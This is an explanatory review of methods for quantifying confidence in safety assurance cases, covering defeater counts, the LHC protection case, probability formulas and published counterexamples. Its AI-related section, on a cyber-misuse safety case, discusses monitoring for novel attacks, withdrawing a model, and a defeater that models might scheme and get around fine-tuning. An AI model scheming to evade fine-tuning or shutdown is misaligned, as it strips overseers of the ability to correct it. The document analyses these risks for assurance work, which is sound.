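The most detailed criticism comes from Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, a NASA report. He traces the measure to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who meant it as a ranking. One of Cohen's examples is an experiment that tested whether bees can tell colours apart by having them find their way back to food on blue cardboard. The bees might have been using the food's shape or smell, so a researcher has to vary those too. Cohen ordered such factors from most to least likely to disprove a hypothesis, and each test in his scheme varies a new factor along with all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passes the third test has therefore also passed the first two, and has better support than one that failed at the third.

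Cohen considered but rejected counting the tests passed, partly because some factors matter much more than others. Goodenough and colleagues kept his notation but dropped his ordering of the factors. According to Graydon, a higher score therefore need not mean stronger support. He imagines a claim about software that rests on a test report. One defeater is that the engineers tested the wrong version, and the other is that random memory errors corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. Resolving either one gives a score of 1|2, but a reviewer would care far more about the first.

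Goodenough's group had seen this problem. In their 2012 report, they acknowledged that defeaters differ in likelihood and promised further work on weighting them. In a 2013 workshop paper, which Graydon quotes, they argue that weights are not essential because, they say, developers don't fill a safety case with far-fetched, harmless hazards to take credit for eliminating them, so they wouldn't do it with defeaters either.

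This reply depends on good faith, which is harder to rely on once approval depends on the score. A developer could also turn 8|10 into 8|8 by leaving the two open doubts off the list. Graydon points out that even honest analysts can arrive at different scores, as with the blocks and paths. He allows that most defeaters might be similar enough in importance for a count to be useful, but in 2016 he knew of no study that had tested this. He recommended renaming the measure and warning readers that nobody had validated it.

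Goodenough and colleagues reply that hazard analysis also produces incomplete lists. Engineers never find every hazard, so they identify as many as is practicable and work with those. This is a fair defence of listing defeaters but a weaker defence of the score, because a reader can't tell from 10|10 how long the search for defeaters took.

Critics also disagree with the method's supporters about whether a resolved defeater should raise confidence at all. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes two positions. On the "deductive" view, resolving a defeater only returns the argument to where it was before anyone raised the doubt. The rules of Assurance 2.0 work this way. On the "defeasible reasoning" view, developers deserve some credit for finding and resolving the doubt, though nobody has defined how much. Each view fits some cases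 better than others. Ruling out a fault that experienced engineers thought quite likely is a reason for more confidence in the system, but resolving the twelve trivial doubts about the drone should not change anyone's confidence.

The count can't record partial answers because it treats each defeater as either eliminated or not. In 2012, Goodenough and colleagues saw only two options for a system that sometimes fails at low temperatures. Developers could fix the system, or narrow the claim by telling users not to operate it below freezing. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, suggests a third option, which is to accept the evidence against a claim and the reduced confidence that results. For example, developers could lower the probability that they have eliminated an existing defeater. A whole number can't express that partial confidence.

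Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who work on real assurance cases. Defeaters were among the most common ways of assessing confidence, along with peer review and checklists, but the interviewees generally preferred methods without numbers. BlackBerry QNX used the eliminative approach when it had its operating system certified in 2018. It describes the approach as "still not quantitative" and credits it with making the assurance case more honest. The company is describing its own work, but the benefit it reports comes from writing the doubts down and doesn't depend on a score.

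### Confidence that changes as evidence arrives

The 2023 version of the method, which Goodenough developed with Diemert and others, replaces the count with four levels of confidence that a defeater is resolved: unknown, low, moderate and high. "Resolved" now means that the developers have reduced the doubt to a level they accept, because they often can't eliminate it completely. For each defeater, they write rules for which combinations of evidence justify each level of confidence. They can also list evidence they don't have yet, so the case includes a plan for raising confidence later.

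For instance, the defeater might be that a sorting routine contains a defect. Under one rule, a code inspection and successful unit tests together justify moderate confidence that the routine has no defect. Under another, adding a formal proof justifies high confidence. The inspection and tests are finished but the proof isn't, so confidence is moderate.

A longer example comes from air traffic control in Canada. Controllers assign each aircraft an identification code, and if two aircraft in the same airspace have the same code, the software might display one aircraft's altitude as the other's. One defeater is that an aircraft could arrive from elsewhere with a code already in use. The developers answer that the system detects duplicates and resolves them quickly enough, and their evidence for detection includes simulations. The simulation scripts come from real operations, but nobody has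 yet analysed whether they cover the known hazardous scenarios. Without that analysis, the rule allows only low confidence that the simulations are broad enough. This low rating carries up through the argument, so the developers can't claim high confidence that they have resolved the original defeater.

Evidence can also lower confidence. If field trials show the software failing in the way a defeater describes, the developers can add the trial reports to the case, with a rule for how much they weaken the answer to that defeater.

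This improves on the count because reviewers can see what is missing and what difference it would make. But the levels depend on engineering judgement, and Diemert and colleagues leave open how to combine several of them, or how much residual doubt a rule should tolerate. A single level can also hide what kind of doubt remains. "Moderate" suits the sorting routine, where the evidence bears on the whole objection but isn't conclusive. It would be misleading for the drone's sensor objection, which still needs to be split because the camera limit helps only with glare.

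### The protection system of the Large Hadron Collider

The fullest public trial of eliminative argumentation concerns the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The collider sends beams of particles in opposite directions around two 27 km rings, and a single beam has as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. An unstable beam can damage the machine, so a protection system monitors for instability and diverts the beams into a large graphite block, ideally within 400 microseconds of a failure.

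In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues describe how a doctoral student and three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company that specialises in assurance cases, built a case for this system from public documents. The work took 91.9 working days and produced a case with 506 elements, 105 of them defeaters. One defeater is that a very dense beam could heat the graphite block beyond its safe temperature. The answer relies on the block's heat capacity and cooling, and on a rule that no experiment may begin while the block is too hot.

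The team left nine defeaters as residual risks because it found no evidence to resolve them. "Residual" here means only that the doubt was still open. Viger and colleagues do not score the case as 96|105, and that score would not reflect the 15 elements of the argument that were also undeveloped.

Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the case, and the team reclassified 27 of the 105 defeaters as a result. Documents the team hadn't consulted answered two of the nine residual doubts, which left seven, although nobody had changed anything on the collider. The experts also found that two of the three defeaters the team had dismissed as irrelevant were relevant. They turned three claims into defeaters and added one new defeater.

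Viger and colleagues calculate a precision of 1 from this review, meaning that the experts confirmed all 102 defeaters the team had considered relevant. They put recall, the share of relevant defeaters the team found, at 102 out of 108, or 0.94. The six misses are the two wrongly dismissed defeaters and the four that resulted from the experts' edits. The recall figure includes only doubts that somebody thought of while reviewing this argument, so a hazard that both the team and the experts overlooked would not lower it.

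Individual doubts show more clearly how the exercise was useful. After the review, the public documents still didn't address ten relevant defeaters in detail, though CERN may well have dealt with some of them internally. Defeaters also showed how parts of the system depend on each other. The equipment that absorbs a diverted beam can do so safely only if the beam has a normal density, which that equipment doesn't control. The engineers recorded this as a defeater and found the answer in another branch of the argument, about the monitors around the ring. They made six such links between branches, all in parts of the argument that dealt with a defeater.

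The conditions were favourable because the collider was a mature machine with extensive documentation. Viger and colleagues expect lower precision and recall for systems still in development. They didn't compare the method with other ways of finding hazards, and they include staff of both Critical Systems Labs and CERN. They later used the same case, among others, to test defeaters suggested by language models. They call the cost negligible next to the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system, but the 91.9 days cover only building and checking the argument. Resolving the seven remaining doubts would be extra.

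## How can the doubt left by partial mitigations be given a probability?

Unlike a count of resolved defeaters, a probability can show that a safeguard will probably work, or that it works against only part of a problem. But an assessor has to combine several probabilities, and the correct formula depends on how the safeguards relate to each other.

Suppose the drone team still worries that the sensors will disagree in cloud or radar clutter and that the drone will then hit another aircraft. It adds three safeguards: better software for combining the sensor data, an alert that tells the pilot to take over, and an automatic descent. The team judges that the software alone would give 90% confidence that no such collision will happen, the alert alone 80%, and the descent alone 70%. Depending on the formula used to combine them, these hypothetical figures give an overall confidence of anywhere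 from 40% to 99.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to postpone such probability calculations until reviewers have found the argument logically sound and every defeater has been refuted, fixed or accepted. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) follows this order and gives no confidence figure for its example case because the case is still too immature. A team can try the formulas earlier to see where its argument is weak, as long as nobody mistakes the results for confidence in a finished case.

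### Product of confidences and sum of doubts

In their 2020 manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby sketched a pattern in which developers start with an initial confidence in a claim, list their doubts about it, and calculate a new confidence from both. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used the same pattern in safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, but described the calculation as "very much a research topic". Assurance 2.0 later adopted two formulas for it.

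- **Product of confidences:** multiply the confidence in all the claims beneath a reasoning step. For the drone this gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%.
- **Sum of doubts:** add up the doubts and subtract the total from 100%. The doubts are 10%, 20% and 30%, so confidence is at least 40%. If the doubts add up to more than 100%, the result is zero.

Both formulas also include the side-claim, which the drone figures leave out for now. The sum-of-doubts formula gives a lower limit that holds however the claims are related. The product formula is correct if the claims are independent, or if each figure already assumes that the earlier claims are true.

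Either way, the team is less confident with three safeguards than with the software alone. The drone avoids the collision if any one of the three works, but the formulas treat every safeguard as necessary, just as the logical rules of Assurance 2.0 require every claim beneath a step to be true.

In an August 2025 note to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the two formulas for general use, for reasons they give in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). Calculated confidence falls with every level of the argument, so the top claim always gets a very low figure. The formulas also largely ignore the shape of the argument. Under the product formula, confidence in the top claim is the product of all the figures at the bottom, however the developers have arranged them. A thorough case would therefore tend to score worse than a thin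 one. Deleting a whole branch of evidence would even raise the result, though it would usually break the reasoning above that branch.

### Four ways for safeguards to combine

The December 2025 method starts from the scenarios in which a claim would be false. Assessors give each scenario a subjective probability, and confidence in the claim depends on how much of the total probability the safeguards eliminate. An additional safeguard therefore raises confidence only if it eliminates scenarios that the others don't.

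If the drone's safeguards are independent, the team multiplies the fractions of doubt they leave. The software leaves 10% doubt, and the alert removes 80% of that, leaving 2%. The descent removes 70% of the remainder, leaving 0.6% doubt, or 99.4% confidence.

At the other extreme, the alert and the descent might help only in situations that the software already handles. This could happen because all three depend on the drone noticing that its sensors disagree. With full overlap, confidence equals the highest of the three figures, the software's 90%. It can't be lower if the figures are right and the alert and the descent don't interfere with the software.

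A third possibility is that each safeguard deals with a separate hazard. The team then averages the confidence figures, weighting each by its hazard's share of the total concern. Suppose the 90% applied only to cloud, the 80% only to radar clutter, and the 70% only to glare on drones without the camera limit. If these hazards made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the concern, confidence would be 45% + 24% + 14%, or 83%. With equal weights it would be 80%. This step needs a side-claim that the hazards don't overlap and that the list is complete, including combinations such as cloud and clutter.

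The weighted average can give credit for a partial mitigation. If glare on drones with the camera limit made up 40% of the original concern, and the team was 95% confident about that part but had no grounds for confidence about the rest, overall confidence would be 38%. Under the logical rules, the same claim would be unsupported. The 38% helps show how much work remains, but it depends heavily on the 40% weight, which is another judgement.

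An average suits a claim about one encounter when nobody knows in advance which hazard the drone will meet. If the claim is that the drone can handle all three hazards, all three safeguards have to work, and the average is too high.

Finally, the safeguards might form a sequence. For example, the software might only recognise the danger, so that the pilot has to respond to the alert and the descent has to follow in time. The team then multiplies the confidences, but each figure must assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. If the team is 90% confident that the software recognises the danger, 80% confident that the pilot then responds, and 70% confident that the descent then succeeds, the result is 50.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the old product formula for this case because the arithmetic is the same.

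| How the three safeguards relate | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 − (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) | At least 40% |
| All are needed, one after another | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 50.4% |
| Each covers a separate hazard of equal weight | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 3 | 80% |
| One is enough, and they overlap fully | Highest of the three | 90% |
| One is enough, and they are independent | 1 − (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3) | 99.4% |

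When dependencies are too complex for any of these formulas, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which judgements depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each. In their example, engineers write a program and its pass-or-fail test criteria from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can affect both. With the probabilities Bloomfield and Rushby chose, an incorrect program would still pass its tests 33% of the time. Passing therefore raises confidence that the program is correct only from about 98.5% to 99.5%. If the engineers first make sure the specification is testable, an incorrect program passes only 13% of the time.

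Bloomfield and Rushby say these probabilities were "plucked from the air" and that the relationships matter more than the values. Someone who understands the system has to draw such a network. Software can't derive it from a safety argument, because the argument doesn't record the dependencies.

### When independence is in doubt

The drone's combined figure of 99.4% relies on a side-claim that the safeguards fail independently. If the team is 90% confident of this, assessors using the December 2025 method multiply the two figures, which gives 0.994 × 0.9, or about 89.5%. That is slightly less than the 90% the team had from the software alone.

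The same thing happens in an example from the report, where tests give 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if they are independent, but 90% confidence in the side-claim lowers this to 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low. But this result is well below the 95% from testing alone, so adding the second kind of evidence seems to have made the program less trustworthy.

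This happens because the multiplication gives no credit at all for the 10% of cases in which independence fails. But the drone's software wouldn't become useless just because it tends to fail at the same time as the alert. A fairer calculation averages over both possibilities:

confidence = P(independent) × confidence if independent + P(not independent) × confidence if not independent

If confidence is still 90% when independence fails, the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.994 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 98.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same kind of average at the end of their report to estimate overall risk when the argument might be wrong, but they don't apply it to the side-claim about independence.

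The 98.5% depends on the second 90% being right. A power fault, for example, could make the safeguards fail together and also make the software less reliable than the team thought. If confidence would be only 50% when independence fails, the average falls to 94.5%. If it would be zero, the average is 89.5%, the same result as multiplying. Multiplying is therefore the most pessimistic version of this calculation, and it suits side-claims whose failure would make the safeguards worthless, such as the claim that the drone runs the software the team tested. If one side-claim covers both independence and a condition of this kind, the team should split it and give each part its own probability.

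Of the remaining 1.5% doubt, about 1 percentage point comes from the possibility that the safeguards aren't independent, and only half a point from the chance that all three fail independently. Raising the team's confidence in the descent from 70% to 80% would reduce the total doubt by about 0.2 points, while raising its confidence in independence from 90% to 95% would reduce it by almost 0.5 points. So the team would probably do better to look for shared causes of failure than to improve the descent.

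Assumptions about independence matter even more when the individual figures are low. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if two claims each have 49% confidence, the probability that at least one is true is 74% if they are independent, but could be anywhere from 49% to 98% if they are not. When developers don't know how claims are related, they can calculate the figure under different assumptions and investigate further if the difference would affect their decision.

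### A block rate is not a confidence level

The 90% for the drone's software is a judgement about how likely a claim is to be true. If the software avoided 90 of 100 simulated aircraft, that 90% would be a measured success rate, and entering it in the formulas as 90% confidence would be a mistake. The same applies to the block rate of a safeguard that blocks harmful requests to an AI model.

The same measurement supports different claims to different degrees. After 90 successes in 100 fair trials, the team could be very confident that the software works more than 80% of the time, and almost certain that it works less than 99% of the time. The result is very weak evidence that the software removes the concern altogether. If the drone met 50 aircraft in cloud and had a 90% chance of avoiding each one, its chance of avoiding all 50 would be about 0.5%.

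A claim that states a rate can also have a confidence level. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of 95% confidence that a system works at least 99.9% of the time. They advise developers who need an explicit failure rate to put it in the claim and support it with statistical reasoning suited to the system.

Comparing a measured score with a threshold can leave out the confidence level. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an AI system with an estimated risk score of 0.18. This is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25, so the organisation considers the system acceptable. If the score were a failure rate from 50 trials, a system with a true rate of 0.25 would score 0.18 or lower about one time in six. With 500 trials, it would almost never do so. The number of trials should therefore strongly affect confidence in the result, but comparing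 0.18 with 0.25 ignores it. *A Structured Approach* also warns that statistical arguments are sensitive to biased data and to the assumptions that events are independent and conditions stay the same.

Assessors' prior beliefs about a system affect what they can conclude from its test record. If a system has run for a given time without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance of another failure-free period of the same length at about 50%. If assessors have good reason to be 95% confident that the system contains no critical faults, they can expect a failure-free period ten times as long from the same record.

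The averaging formula can combine a failure rate with confidence in the argument behind it. Suppose the drone team argues that the drone will miss one aircraft in 1,000 and is 90% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the drone might miss one in ten. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about one in 92, roughly eleven times the claimed rate. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so lowering the claimed rate to one in 10,000 would hardly change the result.

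### Adding up small residual doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby allow two ways of handling an accepted residual doubt in the calculation. Developers can leave it out, because they have already classed the risk as negligible or manageable. Or they can estimate their confidence that the doubt will have no impact, which they must justify in writing, and combine this figure with the others.

Leaving doubts out is reasonable when there are only a few small ones. Suppose each doubt independently has a 0.1% chance of mattering. The chance that at least one of ten will matter is 1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or about 1%. For 100 doubts it is about 9.5%, and for 1,000 about 63%. The confidences have to be multiplied, as in the old product formula, because the case is unaffected only if none of the doubts matters.

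If the doubts aren't independent, their sum still gives an upper limit of 1% for ten and 10% for 100, but the true figure could be much lower. For example, if the same reviewer dismissed 100 similar software warnings, the decisions might all be correct or all be wrong. The chance of any fault could then be as low as 0.1%, but there would be 100 faults at once.

For 100 independent doubts to have a combined probability of 1%, each would need a probability of about 0.01%. Experts can rarely tell 0.01% from 0.1% by judgement alone, yet at 0.1% each the combined probability would be 9.5%. The calculation is therefore better at showing that a list of accepted doubts is too long than at showing that it is short enough.

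These totals also leave out severity. A 0.1% doubt that could at worst lead to an unnecessary descent counts the same as a 0.1% doubt that could lead to a mid-air collision. The drone team would need to add up its doubts separately for each kind of harm. Its doubt about collisions when the sensors disagree, at about 1.5%, would exceed the total for ten of the small doubts.

### Confidence in a cyber-misuse safety case

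Barrett and colleagues tried the two older formulas on part of their cyber-misuse safety case in February 2025. Developers can't test an AI model for kinds of cyberattack that nobody has invented yet. The template they worked from therefore relies on noticing such attacks after release. They expanded this part of the argument into a claim that the developer can detect a novel attack and take the system offline within seven days, and supported it with three further claims:

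- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

Each of the three claims has its own evidence and side-claim. For detection, Barrett and colleagues assumed 60% confidence based on the evidence and 80% confidence in the side-claim, which multiply to 48%. The other two claims came to 81% and 56%, and multiplying all three gives about 22%. A further side-claim is that the three activities follow each other without delay, and 80% confidence in that lowers the result to 17%. Adding the doubts instead of multiplying the confidences gives zero confidence, because the doubts total more than 100%.

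These inputs were hypothetical, so the 17% is not an estimate for any real developer. The reverse calculation, which starts from a target for overall confidence, is more informative. The argument has seven components: three judgements about evidence, three side-claims about evidence, and the side-claim about delays. For 95% confidence overall, each component would need about 99.3%, and the two formulas' results differ by only a fraction of a percentage point. That is higher than the 99% assigned to "very confident" on a scale that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for turning experts' words into numbers.

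Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be extremely hard to justify, especially for judgements about the future. One claim, for instance, depends on whether executives would withdraw a profitable system within a day. The seven components are also only a small part of the full safety case, and 95% may not be enough when the possible harm is severe.

Bloomfield and Rushby reanalysed the example in December 2025 with their new method and got the same 22%. They could not use the formula for independent safeguards or the weighted average, because each stage depends on the one before. The developer can't respond to an attack that nobody has detected. The detection and removal claims were already worded to account for this dependence, so Bloomfield and Rushby consider the product exact here. They leave out the side-claim about delays; including it would lower the result to 17%, as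 before. The result is low because all three stages have to work and confidence in each was low to begin with.

The product is the exact probability that the developer meets all three deadlines, but the claim concerns the seven-day total. If detection took two days and the update took three, the developer could still withdraw the system in time. Barrett and colleagues noticed that a faster update could leave more time for the withdrawal. A model of the total time would fit the claim better and probably give a higher figure.

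The newer formulas can raise confidence within a stage. Barrett and colleagues suggest that monitoring could draw on two sources, criminals' conversations on the dark web and threat reports shared by companies' security teams. If the sources were independent and each gave 60% confidence, confidence in detection would rise from 60% to 84%. The overall result would rise from 17% to about 24%, which is still far too low. The developer would also have to become much more confident that it would update the safety case and withdraw the system on time.

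### Which defeater to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues also use confidence figures to decide the order in which to investigate defeaters. Defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would require the widest changes to the argument or the system. The developers then rank the rest by a score:

score = (probability that the defeater is true + impact of refuting it) ÷ effort

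The quantities are each between 0 and 1, and developers can weight them differently. Impact is how much confidence in the overall claim would rise if developers refuted the defeater.

In the withdrawal example, one defeater is that past attacks have gone undetected for many weeks. Refuting it would raise confidence in the overall claim from 17% to 25%, an impact of 0.08. With a probability of 0.75 and an effort of 0.6, it scores 1.38. Another defeater is that managers might ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure to keep the system running. With a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, it scores 0.85, so the developers would investigate the undetected attacks first.

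With equal weights, impact hardly affects these scores. Without it, they would be 1.25 and 0.81, and their order would be the same. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the impact values are about a tenth the size of the probabilities, and they recommend testing how sensitive a ranking is to the weights.

The score also adds a defeater's impact to its probability. Impact is the benefit of refuting the defeater, but a high probability means that developers are unlikely to refute it. Barrett and colleagues prioritise high-probability defeaters because finding a fatal problem early is useful. That is sensible, but a high score therefore doesn't mean that investigating the defeater is likely to raise confidence. The method also assumes that defeaters are independent, although a single test might provide evidence about several of them.

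### Language models as a panel of estimators

All of these formulas need starting probabilities, and experts' estimates can vary widely. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with language models. They adapted the Delphi method, in which panel members make estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own.

Their panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a technology futurist. The panel made estimates in up to five rounds and stopped early if their standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards members whose answers changed least between rounds.

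Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions had appeared after the model's training data ended, and the answers were known by the time of the test. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, meaning that they matched more closely how often the events happened, even though some of the humans could use more than six months of additional news. The panel's answer was also more likely to be wrong when its members disagreed more, though this result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

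The panel then estimated the probability that each of the template's eight defeaters was true. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, including those for the worries that serious attacks may stay undisclosed (69%) and that developers have incentives not to shut a system down (67%). The panel gave the eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning, a probability of 19%. Over ten runs, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

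Barrett and colleagues value this consistency because an outside reviewer could repeat the procedure and get a similar answer. But consistency doesn't show that the answers are right, because fifty copies of one model share the same training and can all make the same mistake, whatever roles they play. Giving more weight to members that rarely change their answers may also reward stubbornness. A newer model might well do better, but the test on forecasting questions would still be only indirect evidence, because those questions had definite answers. Several of the defeaters are only claims that something "may" happen, so it isn't clear what would count as a correct estimate.

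The estimates would also be of little help in ranking the defeaters. Seven of the eight are within 11 percentage points of each other, so their order under the scoring formula would depend mostly on how much effort the developers expect each investigation to take, which the panel didn't estimate.

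## How far can such confidence figures be trusted?

It is hard to tell whether a calculated confidence figure is right, because there is no known correct value to compare it with. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA instead looked for figures that no sensible assessor would accept. They collected twelve proposals for quantifying confidence and tried to reproduce their worked examples. They then altered the examples, reusing the original inputs, weights and rules where they could. They found unacceptable figures for nine of the twelve proposals. Two of the others had no example they could reproduce, and the last had one that was unsuitable for altering.

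Reusing the original inputs makes it harder for supporters to reply that Graydon and Holloway misapplied a method. One absurd result doesn't show that a method is usually wrong, and Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method might be accurate enough in most cases. But they think its proposers should have to demonstrate this, and only two of the twelve proposals came with any empirical evidence.

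For one of these methods, 31 master's students judged the strength of sample arguments. The method's results differed from a student's judgement by about as much as the student's own repeated judgements differed from each other, roughly one step on a five-point scale. That is encouraging, but the researchers used the same experiment to set the method's parameters and to test it. For the other method, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about it. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but their opinions don't show whether it would.

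### Bayesian belief networks

Five of the proposals use Bayesian belief networks, which map how judgements depend on each other. Each judgement is a node, and when someone observes one, such as a test result, software updates the rest using Bayes' theorem.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's testing example, a faulty specification can cause errors in both the program and the test oracle, which decides whether the program has passed. The specification has a 99% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the program has a 99% chance of being correct and the oracle has a 95% chance. If the specification is faulty, those chances fall to 50% and 2%. An incorrect program passes its tests 5% of the time when the oracle is correct and 30% of the time when the oracle is incorrect.

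The oracle is bad about 6% of the time overall, but 36% of the time when the program is incorrect. This is because about a third of incorrect programs come from a faulty specification, which usually makes the oracle bad too. An analyst who treated incorrect programs and bad oracles as independent would greatly underestimate how many incorrect programs pass.

However, these inputs don't produce the pass rates that Bloomfield and Rushby report for incorrect programs, which are 33%, or 13% if engineers first check that the specification is testable. The inputs give 0.64 × 5% + 0.36 × 30%, or about 14%, and about 8% with the check. The check therefore lowers the pass rate by about 6 percentage points, not 20. Rushby's *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015) has the same inputs and results, so the mismatch has been in print for ten years. It may be a misprint, and the inputs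 were invented, but someone who sees only "33%" can't notice such a mistake, and in a real safety case it could affect which safeguard the developers pay for.

A weak oracle also affects ordinary test statistics. If a system passes 4,602 representative tests, its developers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the oracle misses half of all failures, the same results give them 99% confidence only that it fails less than once in 500 uses.

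Missing evidence is awkward to represent in a belief network. Suppose the drone team has a node for "the drone copes with cloud" but has never flown in cloud. It still has to enter a probability, perhaps 50%, and keep it until it has evidence. A team with conflicting test reports might also enter 50%. The figure is the same, although the first team needs to start testing and the second needs to find out why its tests disagree.

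One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples concerns a network by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng that supports the claim that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated the two hazards on their list. With 85% confidence that the list is complete, confidence in safety is 89.5%. When Graydon and Holloway cut the 85% to 0.1%, which would mean an assessor was almost certain that the list was incomplete, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

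This happens because one table in the network gives the premises at least an 80% chance of being adequate even if the list is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues themselves called that table very arbitrary. The published results also fit a value of 20% for another input, which Graydon and Holloway list as 85%. Using 85% would lower confidence in safety to about 75%, which is still far too high.

### Dempster-Shafer and opinion methods

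Six of the proposals use Dempster-Shafer theory or a close relative, which lets an assessor record ignorance separately from disbelief. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the theory with a noisy sensor that detects the colour of a signal light. The assessor might put 0.5 of the total belief on "red", 0.3 on "red or yellow" and 0.2 on "any of the three colours". Belief in red is then 0.5. The plausibility of red, which is one minus the belief that the light is some other colour, is 1 because none of the evidence counts against red. The difference between belief and plausibility, here 0.5, represents the assessor's ignorance about whether the light is red.

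Confidence in a claim that is either true or false can be recorded as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to one. Audun Jøsang's "opinion triangle" plots them. For the claim that a drone can detect other aircraft in cloud, a team with no flights in cloud can enter 0, 0 and 1. A team whose drone kept missing aircraft in cloud might enter 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05.

A weighted average seems well suited to an incomplete mitigation. Suppose glare is 40% of the concern, and the team rates the limit on the camera mount against it with belief of 0.9, disbelief of 0.05 and uncertainty of 0.05. If the team knows nothing about the other 60%, the weighted average gives belief of 0.36, disbelief of 0.02 and uncertainty of 0.62. A reviewer can see from these figures that the main problem is a lack of evidence.

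But most of the uncertainty may disappear at the next step up the argument, even though nobody has flown in cloud. If the team averages this claim with nine others at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the result is about 0.85, 0.05 and 0.11.

Dempster's rule, the theory's original way of combining independent sources, has a different problem. If one source is completely uncertain, the rule returns the other source's figures unchanged. This is reasonable if the uncertain source was only meant as extra support, but misleading if the argument needed both.

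### One uncontrolled hazard among twenty-one

Graydon and Holloway's clearest counterexample comes from a Dempster-Shafer method by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee. The top claim is that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard. Ayoub and colleagues call belief "sufficiency" and disbelief "insufficiency". These are the inputs:

| Evidence | Sufficiency | Insufficiency | Uncertainty |
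|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Testing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In the original, formal verification deals with one hazard, while fault tree analysis (a study of which failures could combine to cause the hazard) and testing deal with another. Dempster's rule combines these two sources. It adds up the cases where both support the claim, or where one supports it and the other is uncertain, and divides by what remains after removing the cases where they conflict:

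(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.66 ÷ 0.81 = 0.815

Graydon and Holloway extended the example to 21 hazards, with formal verification for each of the first 20. The method gives each hazard equal weight in the average, so the top claim's sufficiency is (20 × 0.8 + 0.815) ÷ 21, or 0.801.

Now suppose that somebody entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof doesn't show what it was meant to show. Graydon and Holloway changed the sufficiency of that evidence to 0.05 and its insufficiency to 0.9. The top claim becomes:

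(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) ÷ 21 = 0.765

The developers no longer have any good reason to think they have dealt with hazard 20, yet sufficiency has dropped by less than four percentage points and uncertainty is still only about 0.1. Ayoub and colleagues don't state a pass mark, but they reject a case when its uncertainty is very high compared with its sufficiency, and this case passes that test.

A flawed proof arguably leaves assessors unsure whether the hazard is controlled, without giving them a reason to think it isn't. Graydon and Holloway therefore repeated the calculation, assigning 0.9 to uncertainty. Sufficiency was again 0.765, and uncertainty rose only to 0.137. Counterevidence made little difference either. When they supposed that operating records showed hazard 21 occurring far more often than the limit allowed, the figure for the top claim fell only to 0.777.

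The result also depends on how the developers divide up the hazards. Graydon and Holloway merged hazards 1 to 19 into one without changing the system or the evidence. They report that sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079, but they seem to have divided by 21 when only three hazards were left. Dividing by three gives 0.555. Uncertainty would then be about 0.07, so the case would probably still pass, contrary to what they say. They are right, though, that regrouping the hazards shouldn't change sufficiency, and dividing by three still lowers it by 21 points.

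The same masking appeared in six of the twelve proposals. In one, assessors had very low confidence that the system met one of its four safety requirements, but the method still assigned 97% of the belief in the top claim to "very high confidence". Other proposals failed in different ways. One scores a hazard log on whether someone independent checked it, whether there are attendance records for the hazard workshops, and whether there is information about the staff's competence. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could check each other's work and get top marks, because the method only requires information about their competence to exist, even if it shows they are incompetent.

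### Does checking soundness first answer the critique?

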